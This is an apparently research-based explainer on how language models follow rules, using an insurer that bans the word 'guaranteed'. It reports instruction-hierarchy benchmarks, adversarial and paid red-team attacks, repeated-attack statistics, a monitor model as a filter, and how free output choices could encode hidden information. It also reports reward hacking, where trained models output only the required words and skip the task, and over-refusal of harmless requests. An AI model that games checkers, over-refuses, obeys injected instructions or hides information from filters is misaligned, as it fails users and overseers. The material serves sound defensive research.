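The training helped with new rules, but the model still failed more than half the time. The gains varied by type of rule. On IFBench, the score rose from 7 to 48 percent for rules about words, but only from 45 to 53 percent for counting rules.

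Unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap between 92 and 45, because IFBench's rules are also difficult by design. In a cleaner test, the researchers removed one category of IFEval rules at a time from the training set and trained again. Removing the length rules or the keyword rules lowered the IFEval score the most, while removing the capital-letter rules or the format rules barely changed it. The small changes may not show transfer from other rules, because before any of this training the model already met 83 percent of the capital-letter rules and 94 percent of the format rules. It met only 69 percent of the length rules, so it had more to learn from training on them.

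The researchers also compared GRPO with DPO, using the same prompts and starting model. On familiar rules, GRPO scored 89.7 and DPO 79.7. On new rules, they scored 30.6 and 29.3, so most of GRPO's advantage disappeared. The model in the table above was also trained with GRPO but scored 44.6 on new rules, which suggests that other details of the training set-up affected scores on new rules more than the choice of algorithm did.

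*VerIF* found broader transfer. Its training instructions were all in English, all single requests, and covered five kinds of rule: length, keywords and format, which code checked, and content and style, which a reasoning model judged. The researchers trained an earlier version of Tülu 3, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 |
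| Rules in a system prompt (SysBench) | 33.2 | 54.7 |
| Several languages, first turn (Multi-IF) | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Several languages, second turn | 50.9 | 65.2 |
| Several languages, third turn | 40.3 | 54.0 |

Scores also rose on most of the IFEval rule types that the training data didn't cover. The improvement on SysBench is encouraging for the insurer, which keeps its rules in a system prompt. However, the SysBench score still dropped by about 25 points between the first and third turns of a conversation, almost as much as before training.

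### Meeting the rule and missing the task

The AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 because the checker rewards a response for obeying the rules even if it ignores the request. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* gives an example. The prompt asks what price would maximize a flower shop's profit, and attaches rules about length, highlighting and five words that must appear. The trained model answered by repeating the five words in bold, without doing any mathematics.

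Adding the reward model brought AlpacaEval back to 31.6, but the score on new rules was only 30. The reward model may not have caused that lower score, because the GRPO run that scored 30.6 on new rules didn't use one.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *LIFT* with Qwen2.5-7B and IFBench's published training set. They also built their own training set, in which the model drafts a document from an outline. Most of the reward for this second set depends on the body of the document, including whether each section covers the content the prompt asked for. The last two rows of the table are benchmarks with more varied, human-written rules, and they resemble neither training set.

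| Test | Before | IFBench's training set | LIFT's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on IFBench's training set shortened the median response from 114 words to 28.5, and longer training shortened it to 18. Some responses contained only the required words. LIFT's training set prevented this, but it hardly improved the scores on any other test. The changes in the last two rows are all under two points, too small to rank the training sets with confidence. But each set produced a large gain on its own kind of test and little gain on others.

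*VerIF* had no such loss in quality, probably because the judge, not code, checked about 78 percent of its training rules. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, although the starting model was weak. When the researchers rewarded only what code could check, the score on CFBench, another benchmark with varied rules, fell from 63 before training to 59.

A reward built only from the insurer's three string rules would therefore be risky, because a reply containing just the disclaimer, an empty greeting and a well-formed record would earn the full reward.

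Newer models do better, but new rules remain a weakness. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench, which Artificial Analysis still uses to compare models (*All evaluations*). Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 more recent models on LIFT's documents. GPT-5.5 earned 96 percent of the available points when each rule applied to one section, but 71 percent when the rules applied to the whole document, as in IFBench. On the whole-document rules, Kimi K3 earned 84 percent, the highest score among the nine models they highlight. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, matched GPT-5.5's score on these rules, so the scores may reflect something other than general ability. A language model judged part of the output, and its scores agreed only moderately well with those of human raters.

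The same tests measured whether rules interfere with one another. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of rules in one section fixed and added rules to other sections. At each step, the score for the unchanged section fell by 5.5 percent with GPT-5 nano and by 0.4 to 1.5 percent with four larger models. A developer who adds a rule to a small model's prompt should therefore retest the old rules.

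### New values, wordings and turns

A model may be given a familiar type of rule with values it was not trained on. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* tested this by, for example, training Tülu 3 with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing it with limits of 1 to 20. Training on values that didn't overlap with the test values always led to lower scores than training on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values did as well as training on the test range, and often better. If the insurer trains a length limit into its model, it should vary the limit during training, even if it currently uses only one.

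Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested smaller changes in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. With Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures.

They then wrote nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reworded the prompt, three changed a value or the task, and three added a compatible rule that didn't count toward the score. The table's first column of scores is for the original prompt alone. For the next three columns, a model had to pass the original and all three variants of one kind, and for the last column, all ten versions.

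| Model | Original | Reworded | Changed value or task | Added rule | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 86.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 37.8% | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 34.2% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

GPT-5's score could have dropped from 95.9 to 78.4 percent even if the variants were no harder. If it failed 4.1 percent of all prompts at random, it would pass ten in a row only 66 percent of the time. The middle columns allow a fairer comparison because each requires four passes. Rewording lowered scores less than changing values or adding rules did. Dong, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reworded prompt still calls for the same response, whereas the other changes make the response harder to plan.

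Rewording a prompt can still lower some models' accuracy. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) tested a reasoning model on 200 IFEval prompts and 600 paraphrases, and its accuracy was notably lower on the paraphrases. The paper's method combines the reasoning model with one trained to follow instructions, and the combined model did about equally well on both sets.

When Dong, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on further variants of IFEval prompts, the share of cases in which it passed all ten versions of a prompt rose above 45 percent. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions lowered that share slightly. The extra variants came from the same 541 prompts as the test, so this doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

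The layout of the conversation also matters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* compared two layouts. In one, a single prompt contains both the request and the rules. In the other, the user first gets an answer, then asks for a rewrite that follows a rule. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on new rules after training on each layout.

| Training data | Rule in the first message | Rule in a later message |
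|---|---|---|
| Rule in the first message | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Rule in a later message | 34.7 | 68.6 |
| Both | 54.8 | 72.9 |

Training only on later messages gave the lowest score on both tests, and training on the mixture gave the highest. On familiar rules, however, each layout did best on the test that matched it.

### Messages that make the forbidden word likely

The storm changes what customers ask but not the insurer's rules or prompt. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how much this kind of change affects whether a model follows a rule in its prompt. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as the name of France's capital. He measured the probability *P* that the model would give that answer when nothing forbade it. He then told the model not to use that word and drew 16 answers to each question, 40,000 in all.

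| Probability of the word before the ban | Questions | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

The following curve, which uses the same function σ as the DPO loss, fits the results:

$$\text{violation rate} = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P)$$

Suppose the insurer's model followed the same curve. For an ordinary message, "guaranteed" has a probability of 0.1 before the ban, and the curve gives a violation rate of 6.5 percent. For a customer who asks whether payment is certain, the probability is 0.9 and the rate is 38.6 percent. In a normal week, 90 percent of messages are ordinary:

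$$0.9 \times 6.5\% + 0.1 \times 38.6\% = 9.7\%$$

After the storm, half of the customers ask whether payment is certain:

$$0.5 \times 6.5\% + 0.5 \times 38.6\% = 22.5\%$$

The violation rate more than doubles, although the model, the rule and the system prompt are the same. An accurate compliance rate from the normal week would have been badly wrong for the next week.

The insurer should run each message through the curve separately. Putting in the average probability after the storm, 0.5, would give 17 percent instead of 22.5.

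These rates come from one fairly small model giving one-word answers, so the insurer can't adopt them for its own system. The curve also shows averages, and individual questions with the same *P* varied widely. The insurer can copy the method by measuring how likely its model is to write "guaranteed" in reply to different kinds of message. Rana's figures come from a revised version of the paper. He found errors in the first version, including in how it calculated *P*, and reran all the experiments.

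Rana also examined why the ban fails. Among questions where *P* was at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when the model's most likely answer obeyed the ban, and by only 0.19 when it didn't. Part of this gap follows from how the groups were defined, because the most likely answer can contain the word only if the word's probability is still high. The model computes its output in 28 successive layers, and the two groups diverged in the last six. When he replaced the model's internal state in these layers with the state from a run without the ban, the forbidden word became more likely in cases where the ban had worked. Doing the same in the first 18 layers had no effect.

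Naming the banned word sometimes made it more likely than it had been without any instruction. This happened in 27 percent of the failures and 13 percent of the successes. Rana suggests describing what to avoid without naming it, but hasn't tested this. For the insurer, that would mean writing "do not promise payment" in the system prompt instead of "do not write 'guaranteed'".

### What still changes for a mask

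A mask would have blocked the word for every question in Rana's test, however likely the word was, but it would have removed much more probability in some cases than in others. The table applies this to the storm. The last row assumes the insurer uses rejection sampling with no instruction in the prompt.

| | Ordinary message | Asks if payment is certain | Normal week | After the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
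| Violations, instruction only | 6.5% | 38.6% | 9.7% | 22.5% |
| Violations, mask | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability the mask removes | 10% | 90% | 18% | 50% |
| Average attempts, rejection sampling | 1.1 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

When the mask removes 90 percent of the probability, the decoder multiplies what remains by ten, and the rest of the reply may get worse, as an earlier section described. The insurer wouldn't see this in its violation count, which stays at zero. To detect it, the insurer would have to track how much probability the mask removes or read a sample of the replies.

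Rejection sampling still works when the prompt is reworded, because the checker evaluates only the response. Dong, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B three attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any attempt met the rules. The model then passed all ten versions more often than Llama-3.3-70B, a far larger model, with one attempt. Outside a benchmark, the checker must be given the rules in the prompt. The insurer can supply its own rules, but if a customer asks for "a short answer, please", a program first has to convert that into a length limit.

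Each new rule also needs a new check, and a check on finished text is easier to write than a mask. Every IFBench rule comes with a Python function that tests a complete response. For the rule requiring two statements per question, the function counts both kinds of sentence and compares the totals. A mask would have to keep a running count and control the ending, as it does for a required disclaimer. Some rules are easier to mask. To enforce "use no word twice", the program can ban each word as soon as the model writes it.

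The check may not fit the new inputs. Rana counted a word in up to four patterns of capital letters, each with and without a space in front, so "Paris" broke the rule but not "Parisian". A mask built from the same patterns would block "Guaranteed" at the start of a sentence but allow "guaranteeing". English words have few such forms, but a fixed list misses many more in Czech. If a customer writes and the model replies in German, the mask will let "garantiert" through, although it means the same as "guaranteed". A learned constraint might do better there, since *VerIF*'s training in English also raised scores in other languages. The insurer could add translations to the list, but only for languages it expects.

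Changing the model can also break a mask. Many programs store a ban as a list of token numbers, and each tokenizer assigns its own numbers. If the insurer switches to a model with a different tokenizer and keeps the old list, the mask will block unrelated pieces of text and let "guaranteed" through. A rule written in characters still works after the switch, but the engine has to recompute which tokens in the new vocabulary the rule allows at each point.

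## Prompts written to break the rule

After the storm, customers accidentally made the word "guaranteed" more likely. Some may do it on purpose, because a written promise from the insurer could help them in a dispute.

The insurer writes the assistant's rules and the customer writes the messages, but the company that trained the model usually adds rules too, and any document the assistant looks up may contain instructions from strangers. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the company trains its models to give priority first to system messages from OpenAI, then to developer messages from a business like the insurer, then to user messages, and last to tool messages from searches and other programs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. So if a customer asks for a letter containing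 "guaranteed", the assistant should write the letter without that word.

This ranking is a learned constraint, so only tests can show how well it holds.

### Tests from 2023 to 2025

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RuLES, a set of 14 scenarios with 19 rules, such as keeping a secret key from the user. A short program checks each reply. Some test messages have nothing to do with the rule, some directly ask the model to break it, and some try to trick the model. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly, but most of the more than 100 models tested failed a significant share of cases.

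Mu and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for text that would make a direct request more effective. For rules about what not to do, the added text lowered the pass rates of three 7-billion-parameter models from 70, 39 and 41 percent to 17, 14 and 19 percent.

In *IHEval*, a benchmark of 3,538 examples, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's failure comes from conflict between instructions. They gave models nine tasks, first as a single message and then with a lower-ranked instruction that contradicted the main one.

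| Task | GPT-4o, no conflict | GPT-4o, conflict | Qwen-2 72B, no conflict | Qwen-2 72B, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting rules, one turn | 89.0 | 49.5 | 81.4 | 35.8 |
| Formatting rules, several turns | 86.5 | 51.0 | 85.0 | 39.5 |
| Extracting information | 90.0 | 77.2 | 74.9 | 53.7 |
| Generating text | 78.0 | 38.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Classifying text | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Refusing access without a password | 99.5 | 91.2 | 97.6 | 36.8 |
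| Keeping the system prompt secret | 100 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 34.7 |
| Instruction within a tool's output | 90.2 | 63.8 | 83.9 | 26.2 |
| Instruction an attacker adds to it | 94.0 | 62.5 | 92.0 | 46.0 |
| Average | 91.9 | 70.0 | 87.6 | 47.8 |

Qwen-2 72B scored highest among the open models when instructions conflicted. GPT-4o protected passwords well but followed formatting rules only about half the time in such conflicts, and the insurer's rules are more like formatting rules than password protection. A reply also loses points if it carries out both instructions or asks which one to follow.

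Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested a conditional rule. In each of the 500 scenarios in their benchmark, PasswordEval, the system prompt contains a password and a piece of confidential information, which the model may reveal only to a user who gives the password. They made each request plainly and then again inside a fixed text designed to persuade the model to break its rules.

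| Model | Kept the secret, plain | Kept the secret, under pressure | Answered with password, plain | Answered with password, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 99.4% | 50.6% | 58.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 94.4% | 15.0% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 83.4% | 37.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 100% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 40.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.8% | 97.8% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

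GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash both had perfect scores on plain requests, but Gemini-2.5-Flash leaked most of its secrets when given adversarial prompts. GPT-4o leaked none, but it responded incorrectly to most users who had the right password. Two automated attacks were usually less effective than the fixed attack text. Sam and colleagues developed those automated attacks against Llama-3 8B and reused them on the other models, so the results don't show what an attack tailored to GPT-4o could do.

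Ordinary software can enforce this rule better than training can. It can check the password itself and put the confidential information into the prompt only if the password is right, so the model never receives information it shouldn't reveal.

### Newer models and ordinary conflicts

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who all work for the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark*. In 499 of their scenarios, the user's request conflicts with a rule in the system prompt. The table shows the share of replies that followed the rule. Its last two columns show the configurations with the highest and lowest overall scores.

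| Subject of the rule | Mean of 32 | GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | Qwen 3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and opinions | 93.8% | 97.9% | 72.6% |
| Details of a permitted tool call | 91.5% | 100% | 74.9% |
| Wording, language and format | 84.5% | 97.9% | 62.0% |
| Accurate reporting of information | 84.5% | 98.8% | 55.5% |
| Confidential data | 82.0% | 95.5% | 56.0% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% | 100% | 41.3% |
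| Average | 84.6% | 98.3% | 60.4% |

The third row covers forbidden words, disclaimers and formats, so it matches the insurer's rules most closely. Without a conflict, the models passed an average of 96.6 percent of comparable tests.

The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. On direct requests to break a rule, average compliance with the rule was 78.3 percent when the prompt only stated it and 93.2 percent when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. The insurer can add such a sentence with almost no effort.

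Models followed the rule slightly less often when requests were indirect. An indirect request makes the forbidden content a natural part of the answer without asking the model to break the rule, as when a customer asks whether payment is certain. Average compliance with the rule was 85.8 percent for direct requests and 83.1 percent for indirect ones. For one version of Grok 4.20, it fell from 96.3 to 86.3 percent.

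McCauley and colleagues also put conflicting instructions into text that a tool returned. Compliance averaged 69.6 percent, but only 49.8 percent when the instruction concerned wording or format. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of these instructions but scored 93.1 percent when the conflicting instructions came from users. An insurer whose assistant reads uploaded documents should therefore test it separately with conflicting instructions in user messages and in documents.

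### Training a model to rank its instructions

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-ranked instructions when lower-ranked ones conflict with them. Each training task consists of a rule, a Python function that checks whether the response follows it, and a slot for a lower-ranked message. The rules are simple, including required words, banned words, disclaimers and valid JSON, so that failures come from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

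A second model fills the gap with a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini fail. It tests the message and revises it based on the result, up to a limited number of times. GPT-5-Mini then writes several replies, the function scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the passing replies more probable. The second model always targets the latest version of GPT-5-Mini, so the messages become harder as training goes on.

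A model could score well on such tasks by refusing everything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones and counted refusals as failures. Without the harmless requests, the score for resisting conflicts rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its score on conflicts between developers and users rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. Training a model to rank one pair of sources better may therefore not improve how it ranks another. OpenAI's four levels form six pairs, and the five levels in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026)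 form ten. After training, GPT-5-Mini did slightly worse in ordinary conversations, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent.

Most of these tests used fixed messages. For a harder test, Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their messages after each failure. The attackers shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and type of task that they broke. The last row adds a second model, described later in this section, that checks the replies.

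| Model under attack | Average attempts per task | Tasks where the attack succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut the attackers' success by about two thirds, even though they tried harder. But they still got the model to break rules that a few lines of Python can check.

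Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that two existing training sets, including OpenAI's, lack conflicts in which the system message and the user's message each give the model a complete task. For example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message between two tags, and the user tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The correct reply is the user's message between the tags. The model learns from such pairs to treat the user's message as material to work on, even when it looks like an instruction.

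Chen and colleagues trained two small models with DPO on 9,544 pairs of right and wrong replies. They measured conflict resistance, the score with a conflict as a percentage of the score without one. Average conflict resistance across RuLES, IHEval, IH-Benchmark and a multilingual test rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. The researchers didn't test attacks designed for the trained models, so they don't know whether the gains would persist under such attacks.

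*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to be as useful to the user as possible while treating compliance with the system prompt as an explicit constraint. The constraint is still learned, because nothing blocks a rule-breaking token when the model writes a reply.

### What persistence adds

Suppose each message a customer sends makes the assistant break a rule with probability *p*. By the same reasoning as for rejection sampling, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is

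$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one violation is 63 percent. A customer with a simple script could send that many messages overnight. To keep the chance below 1 percent, the insurer would need a *p* of about 0.00001.

Like the earlier calculation, this one assumes a single *p* and independent tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, drop the assumption of a single *p*. They studied harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse, and they let the chance of success vary from request to request according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, *α* and *β*. Repeated tries at the same request are still independent. The chance that a randomly chosen request fails *N* times in a row is then

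$$\prod_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j}$$

The first try succeeds with probability *α*/(*α* + *β*). Each failure is evidence that the request is one of the harder ones, so after *j* failures the next try's chance of success drops to *α*/(*α* + *β* + *j*). The table uses *α* = 0.4, a value from one of the paper's simulations, and *β* = 399.6, which keeps the average at 0.001.

| Tries | Same chance for every request | Chance varies between requests |
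|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 73% |

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that an attack that succeeds less often on the first try can overtake another by the fifteenth, so testing each request once may rank attacks wrongly.

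Bans in a prompt vary in the same way. Rana's test showed this with questions that call more or less strongly for the forbidden word. This variation protects the insurer only against someone who keeps repeating one request that is unlikely to break the ban, because a customer who is free to change the question can switch to one that breaks it more easily.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the finished GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker's success rate kept rising. By contrast, resending the same message achieves almost nothing if the assistant uses greedy decoding.

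The paid attackers' results suggest that some tasks were harder than others. If each attempt had a 0.4 percent chance of success, at least one of 52 independent attempts would succeed 19 percent of the time, but the attackers succeeded on only 11.7 percent of tasks. Some of the gap may come from rounding and from differences in how many attempts people made.

### What a mask stops

If a mask blocks the forbidden word, *p* is zero no matter how the customer words the prompt or how many times they try, as long as they can't control the mask. The exceptions described earlier, such as cut-off replies and unmasked reasoning, still apply.

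Several of OpenAI's training tasks, including banned words and valid JSON, set rules that a mask could have enforced exactly. In an example from the appendix of *IH-Challenge*, the system message bans the word "pixel", and the user asks for a definition of it. The reply correctly defines it as a "picture element" but later mentions "pixels per inch". A mask on the string "pixel" would have blocked that mention but not the definition.

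The mask blocks only the strings on its list, and a model can give the same information in another form. The mask would therefore have failed if the ban had been meant to keep the definition secret. Some benchmarks share this weakness. In RuLES, a model that must not reveal the password "Open Sesame" passes if it writes "open sesame", and PasswordEval also checks for exact matches, so both may overstate how well models keep secrets.

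Some products let users choose the output format, and a format supplied by an untrusted user can itself weaken a model's trained refusals.

### A second model as a filter

A learned judge, described earlier, can also filter finished replies before release. It could catch a promise of payment that avoids every banned word, but it can make mistakes.

The monitor that Guo and colleagues tested was a copy of the model it checked. It received the order of priority and the whole conversation, and rated from 1 to 5 its confidence that the reply followed the rules. With the monitor, successful attacks fell from 11.7 percent of tasks (about 31) to 7.1 percent (about 19). The difference is small enough to be partly chance, and the attackers also made fewer attempts per task against the monitored model.

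On fixed test messages, the monitor and four other safeguards did little to improve the trained model. When compliance rose slightly, general ability fell by more, and some safeguards reduced both. The monitor helped more against the attacking model trained with reinforcement learning, which progressed much more slowly when the monitor was on.

Learned judges can be very accurate on ordinary replies. McCauley and colleagues compared their benchmark's judge, GPT 5.6 Terra, with human labels on 300 replies and found no disagreements. However, a judge that is wrong 1 percent of the time would still make no errors in about 1 of 20 such tests, and none of the replies came from someone trying to fool the judge.

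A filter has to catch almost every violation to stop a persistent customer. Suppose the model breaks the rule once in 1,000 tries and the filter misses a share *m* of these violations at random. The chance that a violation gets through on any one try is then 0.001 × *m*. Without the filter, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 tries is 63 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, the filter would have to catch 99 of every 100 violations. The monitor in OpenAI's test roughly halved the success rate per attempt.

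Even a perfect filter can only select from the replies the model writes. Mu and colleagues had Llama-2 7B write 32 replies to each test message and used the RuLES benchmark's own checking program to pick the best. This raised the score by about 3.3 points out of 10 but took 32 times as much computation.

### Limits in principle

Even good training can only make a forbidden text less likely, never impossible, because the model's probabilities stay above zero. If a customer can send unlimited independent messages and the decoder samples from all tokens, the text will eventually appear. But at a probability of 10⁻³⁰ per message, the expected wait is far longer than a human lifetime, so the measured rate matters more than the fact that the text must eventually appear.

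When a model's output is a computer program, no filter can correctly decide in every case whether running the program would print a forbidden word. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, which assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory and that the filter always gives an answer. A filter can stop every program that would print a forbidden word by blocking all those it can't verify, but it will then block some harmless programs too.

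If a mask allows *M* possible replies, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ *M* bits of information, whichever words the mask forbids. For example, twenty free choices between two words give more than a million possible replies, enough in principle to encode any six-digit number. This works only if the model has the information and encodes it as asked, and the customer knows how to decode the reply.

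A narrow format can limit how much information a customer extracts from each reply. By the same calculation, the status field in the insurer's claim record, which has three permitted values, can carry at most 1.6 bits per reply, however the customer words the request. A customer who sends many messages could collect that much each time. The free-text message has no comparable limit, even with the word "guaranteed" removed.

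## Combining the methods and testing the result

A developer can train a model to follow a rule and also enforce that rule with a mask during decoding. Training raises the probability the model gives to allowed tokens, so the mask has less to remove. The mask then blocks the violations that would remain after training.

Reddy and colleagues measure how far a mask shifts the model's next-token distribution as ln(1/*α*), where *α* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If the model gives "guaranteed" a probability of 0.40 after "Your payout is", banning it leaves *α* at 0.60, a shift of 0.51. If training first lowers that probability to 0.01, the shift is only 0.01. The shifts add up over a text. For a 30-token record, the total is 3.2 if *α* is 0.9 at every step and 0.3 if it is 0.99. They raised *α* by putting a draft in the prompt, but training on the required format should also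 raise it.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking the final answer generally improves it. With the prompt and reasoning fixed, the mask divides the probability of each valid answer by its *α* values, which are never above 1. A correct answer in the right format is therefore at least as probable as it was without the mask. The losses on MATH500 are consistent with this, because those scores also counted correct answers written in ordinary prose.

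OpenAI combined the two methods when it launched Structured Outputs in August 2024. In its test, schema training alone brought GPT-4o to 93 percent validity, and adding the mask raised that to 100 percent. At 93 percent validity, an insurer that produces 10,000 records a day would have about 700 invalid ones. An older model, gpt-4-0613, scored under 40 percent, but the two models differ in more than schema training.

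### Training under the mask

Tuccio and colleagues train a model with the same mask it will use when generating text. One of their tasks is to turn English sentences into glosses, capitalized labels for signs in a sign language. For one sentence, the most probable first token was "THE", at 0.82. The mask then allowed only glosses that begin with those letters, so greedy decoding had to complete "THEREFORE-DESC" with tokens that had almost no probability. Beam search avoided this error but replaced three meaningful words with "X", a generic gloss.

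Their method, GrammarRL, needs example inputs but no correct answers. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Generate three random outputs under the mask, and add the best result of a beam search with room for three texts. All four outputs are valid.
2. Score each output with a frozen copy of the starting model, with the mask off.
3. Subtract the average score of the other three outputs. Training makes an output more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

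The score for input *x* and output *y* combines two rewards:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\ln p_0(y \mid x)}{|y|\,\sigma_1} + \lambda\,\frac{\ln p_0(x \mid y)}{|x|\,\sigma_2}$$

Here *p*₀ is the frozen model, and |*x*| and |*y*| are lengths in tokens. The direct reward, on the left, is high when the output is probable given the input. The reverse reward is high when the model could reconstruct the input from the output. The constants *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ put the two rewards on the same scale, and *λ* is 0.5 by default.

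Each reward has a weakness. Tuccio and colleagues also had models extract the names of people, organizations and places into JSON, where an empty field is always valid. Trained on the direct reward alone, the 1B model left empty 24 percent of the fields that should have held a name, compared with 9 percent before training. With the reverse reward alone, it left only 2 percent empty, but in the gloss task it more often fell into traps like "THEREFORE-DESC".

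The third task was to sort research abstracts into a field and a subfield. The table gives BLEU for glosses and F1 for the other two tasks. F1 penalizes both missing and wrong items. All the methods use the mask.

| Task | Llama model | Greedy | Beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
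| Abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL beat greedy decoding in every row, by 9.8 points on average. Its average gain over beam search was 3.6 points. Both averages mix two different measures, so they are only rough guides.

Beam search on the untrained model still did better at extracting names, by 7 points with the 8B model. The equal mix of rewards may have been a poor choice for this task, because the direct reward alone scored 86.1. The best mix varied by task. Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could also have affected the results.

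Training took 5 to 18 hours on one H100. Beam search that keeps three candidate texts uses about three times as much compute as greedy decoding. By the earlier break-even formula, training that replaces this beam search saves as much compute as it used after 2.5 to 9 GPU-hours of ordinary generation. However, a new grammar, such as one with a fourth claim status, requires new training.

### Training on a schema checker

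GrammarRL needs no reward for validity because the mask ensures it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, trained models without a mask and used a schema checker as part of the reward. They collected about 40,000 schemas and kept 3,746 for testing. An all-or-nothing score gave the model too little to learn from, so their checker scored each output by the share of its tokens that were correct. The model also learned to write comments about the structure before each field, and the checker ignored these comments.

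| Llama-3.1 8B | Complicated schemas | Rules in field descriptions | Special characters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3% | 33.1% | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.6% | 46.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 78.7% | 69.9% | 79.7% |

After reinforcement learning, one output in five still failed. A mask could have prevented many of these failures, but the second column covers rules such as "use a strong password", which a schema mask doesn't enforce because they appear only in a field's description. The training also lowered the model's score on GSM8K problems answered in JSON from 95.9 to 90.9 percent.

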